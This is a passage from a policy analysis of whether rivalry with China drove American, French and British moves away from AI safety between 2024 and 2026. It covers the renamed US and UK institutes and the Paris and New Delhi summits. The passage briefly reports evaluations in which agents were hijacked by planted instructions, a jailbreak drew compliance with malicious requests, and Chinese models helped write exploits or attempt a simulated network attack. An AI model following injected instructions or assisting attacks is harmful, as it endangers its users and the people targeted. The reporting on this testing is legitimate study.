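Some conservatives objected to the reporting rule itself on grounds of presidential power, an objection that doesn't depend on any view about China. Biden had based the rule on the Defense Production Act, and several Republicans in Congress considered this a misuse of the statute, according to ARI. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, praised the revocation in a statement quoted in The Washington Times for "preserving the proper limits of presidential emergency powers", though it also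 mentioned keeping the United States a "global technology leader". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute complained of "unilateral authority" in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*. He thought Biden should have worked with Congress, where support for AI legislation had been growing in both parties.

### Lobbying

Andreessen and Horowitz had money at stake as well as views about China. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in smaller AI companies, which feared that safety rules would favour large competitors. JD Vance, a former venture capitalist whom Trump chose as his running mate, made this argument about domestic competition to the Senate in July 2024, warning that "preemptive overregulation" would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have".

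Axios (2025) reported that a16z had "made inroads" with the new administration after feeling that it had not pressed its agenda hard enough while Biden was preparing his order. Andreessen had objected to the order's provision on frontier models, so lobbying also explains why that provision ended in January 2025, which the dispute over bias does not explain.

The dates limit how much lobbying can explain, as they do for DeepSeek. Trump promised in December 2023 to revoke the order, and the public evidence of Andreessen's and Horowitz's involvement comes from the following summer. They may have strengthened the promise or given Trump a second reason for it. The complaint about "innovation" was in the platform by July 2024, and investors' influence is one possible source, but it is unclear whether the dinner took place before or after the platform was drafted.

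Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir belonged to a coalition of more than 45 organisations that urged Congress to establish the AI Safety Institute in law, so the industry as a whole was not asking for an end to federal work on AI safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped lead the coalition and so had an interest in stressing its breadth, but the companies' support was public. The lobbying explanation therefore applies mainly to one group of investors and the firms they backed.

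### The grade for the revocation

Rivalry with China was *mostly justification* in this case. Trump would probably have revoked the order on his first day even if China had no AI industry, because he had promised to revoke it for other reasons and was cancelling dozens of Biden's other policies at the same time. The wish to undo a Democratic president's policies best explains the date and scope of the revocation, and hostility to rules on bias best explains why Republicans singled out the AI order in their platform. Lobbying probably helped, though its effect is harder to measure. The argument about a race with China came mostly from Trump's supporters, and in his own texts Trump went no further than "dominance" and "leadership".

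This judgment is weakest on the reporting rule. Trump was committed to cancelling Biden's order, but he could have reissued the duty to report safety tests under his own name. Axios had expected him to do much the same with the whole order. If papers from the transition show that his advisers considered keeping the reporting rule and decided against it because of China, rivalry would count as a contributing cause. The same could be true if a record of the dinner with Andreessen and Horowitz showed that their warnings about China turned a complaint about censorship into opposition to safety testing. Rivalry would count as a main cause only if the papers showed that Trump had been ready to drop his promise until someone raised China's progress. Drafts that listed the AI order as just another Biden policy would confirm the present judgment.

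## What changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed?

The US AI Safety Institute kept its name for about four months after Trump revoked Biden's executive order. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has been part of NIST under all three names.

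Renaming an office does not weaken it if its tasks, staff, funding, access to AI models and freedom to publish stay the same. Lutnick changed some of the centre's tasks in June 2025, but most of the damage to its capacity came in 2026, about a year after the renaming.

### The tasks before and after June 2025

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the renamed institute. The table compares them with those in Biden's October 2024 memorandum and with the institute's earlier priorities, as described in Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

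| Task | Under Biden | From June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing with AI companies | Main point of contact in government | Main point of contact in government | Kept |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements, including with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Test for them | Test for them, as "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
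| Models that act maliciously on their own or automate the building of other models | Test for both | Not mentioned | Dropped from the list |
| Marking AI-generated content | A priority in 2024 | Not mentioned | Dropped from the list |
| Guidance for developers | How to manage the risks of their models | How to measure and improve security, plus voluntary standards | Narrowed |
| Other governments | Cooperation with allies | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" rules on American technology; secure US "dominance" of international standards | Redirected |
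| Adversaries' AI systems | Not listed | Assess their capabilities, their adoption, hidden back doors and covert influence | Added |
| International AI competition | Not listed | Assess its state | Added |

The omissions are weaker evidence than they seem, because Lutnick introduced cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons with the words "such as". His staff could therefore go on testing for loss of human control without disobeying him. Still, the word "demonstrable" favours dangers that evaluators can already show over those researchers expect from later models. The new wording on guidance may also matter, because if Lutnick meant "security" in the narrow sense of Biden's memorandum, he removed accidents and unintended behaviour from the centre's guidelines.

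Lutnick's explanation of the change is unclear. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He then said that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory" and saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. The institute never had the power to limit innovators, so it is hard to tell which standards Lutnick was lifting.

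Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls the renaming "more than cosmetic". That is true of the centre's international work, where Lutnick replaced cooperation on safety with the defence of American companies, but less clearly true of its work on American frontier models, which it still tested only with the developers' consent.

### Which changes does rivalry explain?

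Rivalry with China is the obvious reason for the new work on adversaries' AI. Lutnick announced the work more than four months after DeepSeek released R1, so, unlike the revocation of Biden's order, it came late enough to be a response to that release. Lutnick did not name China, but he asked for assessments of "adversary AI systems", and Trump's AI Action Plan later that year directed CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. Officials would also have little reason to search foreign software for back doors unless they regarded the supplier's government as hostile.

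Competition with China explains CAISI's task of opposing foreign regulation less well. The task applies to every foreign government, including allies that have no part in that competition. American companies would want lighter rules abroad even if they had no Chinese competitors, and an administration that wanted growth or listened to lobbyists would have given CAISI the same task. One can still argue that a European rule helps Chinese companies by slowing American ones. The aim of dominating international standards could come from either competition with China or commercial interests.

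Rivalry is weakest as an explanation for what Lutnick removed. He said he objected to censorship, the same reason Trump gave for opposing Biden's order in 2023. Lutnick mentioned adversaries when he described the new tasks, but not when he justified loosening the old standards. His statement therefore suggests that he dropped "safety" for ideological reasons and that rivalry motivated part of what replaced it.

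### The evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI carried out the new task in its first large report, which was published on 30 September 2025 and summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standardised sets of questions or tasks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

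The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by planting malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow those instructions, for example by sending phishing emails in a simulated office. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

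Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He was using the results to promote American products, which a safety institute would not normally do. But the tests covered ordinary safety questions, such as how easily an attacker can hijack a model, which a developer needs to know when building a product on a downloaded Chinese model.

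Later reports were less useful for promoting American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, found that the model, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, still trailed the leading American models but was the most capable Chinese model at its release. It agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

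NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, gives the most careful estimate of the gap between the two countries. CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

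p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these values to results from many models, giving equal weight to five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics). It then converted abilities to a scale on which each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

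DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek had reported that its model matched American systems only two months old. The choice of tests accounts for much of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private test is probably the better guide. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which did not support Lutnick's case.

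Two more reports followed in July 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), this Chinese model matched an American one from the previous December in overall ability and one from February in cyber ability. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), records that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the model and that it never refused to help on ten tasks that involved writing working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

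CAISI produced the other July report with its British counterpart, which had also changed its name, from "Safety" to "Security". Practical cooperation with Britain had therefore survived the renaming, at least for testing a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether Moonshot's newest model could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

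All five reports are about Chinese models and use American ones mostly for comparison. CAISI's public evaluations had shifted towards Chinese competition, much as Lutnick had asked, but it continued to examine American models out of public view.

### Directors and public reports in 2026

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which the administration was feuding with.

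Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports a Commerce official's statement that everyone had understood Fall's appointment as interim from the start. If so, his departure is less alarming than the headlines suggested, but the centre had also lacked a permanent director since Burns left. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting head and still held both jobs in November.

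Between the two departures, the White House restricted what the centre could tell the public. On 5 May, Commerce announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI would give CAISI new models to test before release. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website within a week. White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on AI testing, according to anonymous sources quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by the Hindustan Times.

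According to the same story, the public reports stopped in June 2026. About a week after Trump signed that order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. Some officials believed that Cairncross and his allies also wanted more control over testing. The halt came amid alarm about American models, especially Anthropic's Mythos, which could carry out cyberattacks. None of the reported reasons concerned Chinese progress.

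The halt was not complete, because reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July. Officials may have exempted Chinese models because reports on them served the competition with China. A more mundane possibility is that these reports revealed less that a company or a security agency would want kept secret, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 and Moonshot had promised to release Kimi K3's weights too. By August members of Congress were asking why reports had stopped, and on 8 November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described the centre as no longer publishing its research.

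Technical work continued after both changes of name. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a weapon-maker. Scale developed it with the centre under an agreement announced in February 2025, before the first renaming. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. This is safety research in the sense of Biden's memorandum, although the company, rather than the centre, announced the results.

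### Money and influence

The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what Britain gives its institute. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 by adding half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, and says that Britain's institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The two accounts agree fairly well, since both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. They show that the United States runs a small testing body, but because they compare it with its British counterpart rather than with its own past, they don't show whether the renaming shrank it.

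The centre's influence is more doubtful than its expertise. Transformer reports that it still has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, and that it was still testing frontier models in July 2026. But its evaluations seem to have had little effect on the administration's decision that summer about whether to restrict Anthropic's most powerful models. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, so this comparison may understate its work.

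At least one large AI company, OpenAI, did not want a weaker centre. In June it called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and its executives talked to administration officials about preserving the unit's power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models. Industry influence was not all on one side, so lobbying is a poor explanation for the halt in reports.

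Some members of Congress wanted to protect the centre by writing it into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June 2026, would have done so and raised the centre's funding to $20 million. A draft of another bill, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million. Either would have made the centre harder to dismantle than the original institute, which a Commerce Secretary could redirect without legislation.

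### Moving closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026, CNA carried a Reuters summary of a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

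Supporters of the arrangement argue that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of the summer partly support their argument, because the centre had been at a distance from the White House and largely ignored. Officials who work near the president's advisers can at least show them test results before a decision.

Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused in November to release key documents on its voluntary testing framework,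 which supports his complaint.

Both sides could be right, since a body can gain influence inside government while outsiders lose the ability to check its work. The centre had little independence left to lose, because the White House had already removed its director and halted its reports while the centre nominally answered to Commerce. The harm from the move depends on whether the centre resumes publishing. Published reports would let readers see whether its findings ever embarrass the administration or a favoured company. Without them, even accurate and influential tests would do little to reassure anyone outside government.

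### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

The second renaming followed Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute, places no duty on companies and contains no penalty. For now, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one. On 30 September NIST updated its AI topic page, now titled *Super intelligence*, and by 12 October the centre had its third name.

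The White House presents the new term in the language of competition. The front page of its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, reads, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." But changing the term does not help American companies build better models, and there is no sign that it changed what the centre's staff do, so it isn't a retreat in itself.

One provision could later widen or narrow the range of systems that current AI laws cover. It gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" that might replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress can adopt the new definition.

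### The grade for the renaming

Competition with China was one cause of the redirection in June 2025. Lutnick would probably have dropped the word "safety" anyway, given his complaint about censorship and the administration's dislike of Biden's AI policies. But without that competition, he would have had little reason to make studying foreign models one of the centre's main tasks, and its public reports would have been very different. The competition may also have helped keep the office open by giving it work the new administration valued.

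The grade does not cover the losses of 2026. The known reasons for them are a feud with Anthropic, a struggle among officials over who controls testing, and fear of what American models can do. Officials did not cite China as a reason for dismissing Burns or halting reports, so there is no race argument to assess. On the consistency test, those decisions are also evidence against rivalry as the explanation, because a government that put competition with China first would have had good reason to fund and staff the office that measures China's progress.

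## Why did the 2025 Paris summit turn from safety to competitiveness?

The organisers of the international AI summits dropped the word "safety" several months before Lutnick did. The third summit, following Bletchley and Seoul, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France hosted it, with India as co-chair, and named it the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used the event to attract investment. JD Vance, by then vice president, told the delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

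### The Bletchley and Paris declarations

*France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Paris declaration as a very short statement on wider access to AI, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. The table compares the Paris and Bletchley declarations.

| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Possible catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | AI should be "safe" and "secure and trustworthy"; no comparable warning |
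| Testing | Developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | None among the main agreed actions |
| Further work | Shared evidence on frontier risks, a safety research network and more summits | A platform and incubator for public-interest AI, more attention to AI's environmental effects, and observatories to study its effect on jobs |

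The declaration's signatories called for "safe" AI, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported, but none of the actions CSIS lists deals with dangerous models. CSIS's conclusion that the concept of AI safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents is therefore only slightly too strong.

The Paris summit was a retreat from earlier commitments, though those were vague. In the Bletchley text, published by the UK government, participants had resolved to work on frontier risks through "future international AI Safety Summits", among other channels. In Seoul, governments had aimed to bring proposals on thresholds for severe risk to the French summit, but France gave the meeting a different purpose.

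Some safety work continued around the summit. A week earlier, France had announced INESIA, its own equivalent of an AI safety institute (Neuillé, *From Safety To Action*, 2025). *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around Paris and that the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. Yoshua Bengio, who led the report, said world leaders needed to take AI's major risks much more seriously and that the summit had "missed this opportunity". Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quotes both him and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who also asked for more urgency.

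### How France set the agenda

In March 2024 Macron put Anne Bouverot, an engineer and former telecoms executive, in charge of the summit, according to AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association. On 19 July 2024 she explained on a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024) why "action" had replaced "safety" in the summit's name. "Safety", she said, "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so holds people back. She chose "action" because, after two summits, governments had to show that they were not "just meeting to meet".

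Bouverot wanted to continue testing, publish the results except where national security was involved, and replace further voluntary commitments with technical standards. But she doubted that a summit about red-teaming and frontier models would mean much to ordinary citizens, and preferred to talk about what AI could do for cancer detection, education and the climate.

Bouverot gave her interview more than three months before the American election and six months before DeepSeek released R1. She said nobody knew who would win the election. Working groups had begun preparing the summit that summer, and more than 800 people eventually took part in them, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*. The groups had five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The "trust in AI" theme covered the subjects of the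 earlier summits. The agenda did not mention loss of human control, a risk for which Bouverot said there was no evidence.

The timing rules out both Trump's return to office and DeepSeek's R1 as causes of the change of agenda. Diplomats finished the declaration after Trump took office, so his officials could still have influenced its wording. Vance's speech came too late to do so, because the EU's member states had approved the text five days earlier, on 6 February (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025). If American diplomats tried to change the draft in January, they failed to remove the language that Washington reportedly disliked most.

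### China, the United States or economic decline?

The French organisers hoped to make Europe "a credible contender" in an industry shaped by competition between the United States and China, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI over the following few years. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, then announced €200 billion for Europe as a whole. RUSI calls the European money an investment fund, but according to CSIS, €150 billion of it had been pledged by more than 60 companies and investors, and the other €50 billion was an addition the Commission proposed.

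The French government seems to have worried less about China than about dependence on American companies. Bouverot did not mention China in her interview. She praised American investors and universities and described France's efforts to build something similar. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called for AI systems that "preserve our sovereignty". According to Neuillé, France wanted more independence from the major powers and supported Mistral, a French developer of open models, as an alternative to American leaders such as OpenAI. But it still needed American chips and capital, and could not risk breaking with Washington.

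France treated China more as a partner. In May 2024, the two countries had issued a joint declaration on AI that covered its safety risks, and China sent a vice premier to Paris (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). Neuillé suggested that even DeepSeek's success might help France by increasing interest in cheaper open-source models and so strengthening Mistral's position.

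Fear of economic decline is better documented. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, France had joined Germany and Italy in trying to loosen it, arguing that it could kill Mistral and other promising European companies. At the summit, Macron called for less red tape, according to the German broadcaster DW. But he didn't reject regulation altogether, telling delegates, "We need these rules for AI to move forward."

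Two other causes had little to do with competition. One was that many people disliked Bletchley's emphasis on catastrophe. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, an opinion piece, argues that "AI safety" had always implied the extinction of humanity and that policymakers were embarrassed to be seen endorsing science fiction. The previous July, Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France had an opportunity, provided it first worked out an alternative vision.

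The larger guest list also contributed to the turn. Britain had limited Bletchley to 100 people from about 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. Most of these countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Bouverot reported that wherever she travelled, people asked for access to computing power, data and training. A summit that included these countries was bound to spend less time on the dangers of a few companies' models.

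Rivalry between the United States and China was *mostly justification* for the change of agenda. It made AI look like a contest that Europe might lose, and von der Leyen told delegates that leadership in the global race was still "up for grabs". But even if China had no AI industry, France would still have depended on American companies and faced the same complaints about Bletchley. Even this grade may overstate China's part, because the French organisers seldom cited it as a reason. Rivalry would count as a contributing cause if papers from early 2024 showed that Macron's advisers had dropped "safety" because they feared that safety rules would weaken Europe's position against China.

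### Vance's speech

Vance spoke on 11 February for about fifteen minutes, in his first foreign address as vice president. Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), does not contain the word "China", but one passage is clearly about the country.

US Vice President JD Vance began by arguing that governments are too cautious about new technology and that AI calls for the opposite attitude. He saw the prospect of a new industrial revolution but said it would "never come to pass" if regulation deterred innovators from taking risks. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by building power plants and chip factories. The word "won" implies a race, but he did not say against whom. Near the end he added that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window", though he proposed no tests or limits for American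 models.

He directed his warning about "excessive regulation" mainly at Europe. He said such regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors, a point he had already made to the Senate in July 2024. He named two European laws, the Digital Services Act, which covers online content and which he associated with censorship, and the General Data Protection Regulation, which he said burdened small firms with endless legal costs. Neither is a law on the safety of AI models, and he did not name the AI Act. He complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and said the United States would not accept it. This complaint did not depend on competition with China.

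Vance said the United States had every component of AI, from chip design to applications, and would keep its lead. He said the most powerful systems would be built there with American chips. He also wanted the United States to be the "partner of choice" for other countries. This was partly a sales pitch against European competitors as much as Chinese ones.

Vance's warning about authoritarian states was about China. He accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to censor speech, spy on users and rewrite history, and said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI for military purposes. He reminded delegates of cheap, subsidised exports "from CCTV to 5G equipment", both markets in which Chinese companies are prominent. He said buying from such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". CSIS read the passage as a hint at China, and DW reported it alongside DeepSeek's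 recent success.

Vance responded to European regulation by asking governments to loosen their rules. He treated authoritarian states separately, promising to protect American chips and models from theft and advising other countries not to buy from those states. He did not make the race argument, and came closest to it when he said that holding back on AI would endanger the political project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which welcomed the speech, connects his attack on European rules with the effort to counter authoritarian states, a connection that listeners could reasonably make but that Vance did not state.

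### Who signed

According to CSIS, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the Paris declaration, more than at either earlier summit. China, India and France were among them. Britain and the United States appear to have refused to sign for different reasons.

The British government said that it agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity" on global governance and too little on the "harder questions" of national security. Five months later, Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Neither she nor the government's spokesperson mentioned China. If their explanation is true, Britain refused to sign because the declaration was too weak on security, which would be the opposite of a retreat.

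Not everyone believed Britain's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the declaration Britain disagreed with. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentions earlier reports that Britain would stay out after the Americans objected to the wording. Trump had also just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium, and Britain wanted to keep good relations with him. A trade body for British AI companies welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work with "our US partners". The government denied any such motive. A Downing Street spokesperson said, "This isn't about the US," and LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best for British people’* reports a similar denial from the communities minister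 Alex Norris.

The American government gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS reports that the government objected to the declaration's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These reported objections fit the ideology behind Trump's revocation of Biden's orders three weeks earlier, and none of them concerns China.

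The United States withdrew from very little by refusing to sign the declaration, which did not commit anyone to test a model. Vance's speech was the larger change. The previous administration had promoted international work on AI safety, but Vance told the Paris summit that his government had other priorities.

### The 2026 summit in New Delhi

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits, but India hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that many participants hoped the summit would help middle powers and prevent a few American and Chinese companies from taking most of AI's benefits. France had given similar reasons for its summit a year earlier.

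The New Delhi Declaration, reproduced in full in Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Under "Secure and Trusted AI", one of its seven themes, the participants recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that allow innovation. They agreed only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The closest the declaration comes to a commitment on testing is the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text.

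Eighty-six countries and two international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration at first, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. ThePrint (2026) lists the United States, Britain, China and Russia among the endorsers.

Britain's explanation for not signing the Paris declaration is harder to accept because it later endorsed the New Delhi text, which offers no more clarity on global governance and hardly touches national security. British ministers may have lowered their demands over the year. A simpler possibility is that Britain preferred to side with the United States both times, although no published document confirms this.

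China's signature was probably not the reason the United States declined to sign in Paris in 2025. Biden's government had signed alongside China at Bletchley, and the United States later endorsed the New Delhi declaration even though China did too.

A defender of the rivalry explanation could answer that Washington was worried about the rules themselves. Adamson and Madhani reported that Beijing wanted a part in setting global AI standards, and a declaration in favour of stronger international governance might have helped it. The New Delhi declaration offered China no such help, because it stresses national sovereignty and voluntary measures. That would explain why the United States could accept one declaration and reject the other. But a simple dislike of international rules would explain this too, and it also explains the reported complaints about diversity and inclusivity. The word "inclusive"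 is in the title of the Paris declaration and absent from the New Delhi declaration. The environmental complaint is less convincing, since the New Delhi declaration also mentions AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources.

Rivalry was *mostly justification* for the American refusal as well, although there is less evidence for this than for the French agenda. Vance's warnings about authoritarian states linked the refusal to competition with China, but the government would probably have rejected the same language about inclusivity and global governance without that rivalry. The best check would be the comments that American diplomats made on the drafts in January and February 2025. If they asked for changes because of what China might gain from the text, rivalry was at least a contributing cause.

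## Did competition with China move Britain and the European Union?

Britain and the European Union (EU) both pulled back from AI safety commitments in 2025 and 2026, although neither is a leading contender in the AI competition between the United States and China. This makes them useful for the comparison test. But both depend on American companies, chips and trade, so that competition could still have influenced them through Washington.

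### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

Peter Kyle, then Britain's Technology Secretary, renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives national security, crime and economic growth as the reasons.

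Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", but according to the same document, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI.

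This narrowed the institute's 2023 remit, which had covered bias. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from it. Experts quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* saw a pivot from safety to national security. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied in effect that it had focused on security from the start.

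The British institute kept loss of human control in its remit after it was renamed. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* calls losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic" and says the institute's scientists wanted to understand how it could happen. The British renaming changed less than the American one, because Howard Lutnick left loss of control off the American institute's list of tasks that June.

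Kyle did not name China in the release, the speech or the letter. The release contains five promises of growth in one form or another. He mentioned DeepSeek once, as an example of how suddenly innovation can happen. DeepSeek probably also prompted his instruction to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", since its R1 model was less than four weeks old. He came closest to the race argument when he urged "the democratic world" to maintain its leadership in AI, but he was arguing that governments must understand the technology, and he denied that testing was a "blocker to innovation".

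Kyle may have excluded bias and free speech to protect the institute's relations with the new Trump administration. Trump's complaints about AI policy were about those two subjects, and Vance had attacked European regulation three days earlier. Kyle's own explanation, that the staff were scientists and not politicians, is also plausible.

### The institute since 2025

The institute has grown under its new name. It had 23 technical researchers in early 2024, and in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), put the number of technical experts at over a hundred. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a further £120 million for the institute in the October 2026 budget. The AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Its stated mission is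 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is broader than "security" suggests.

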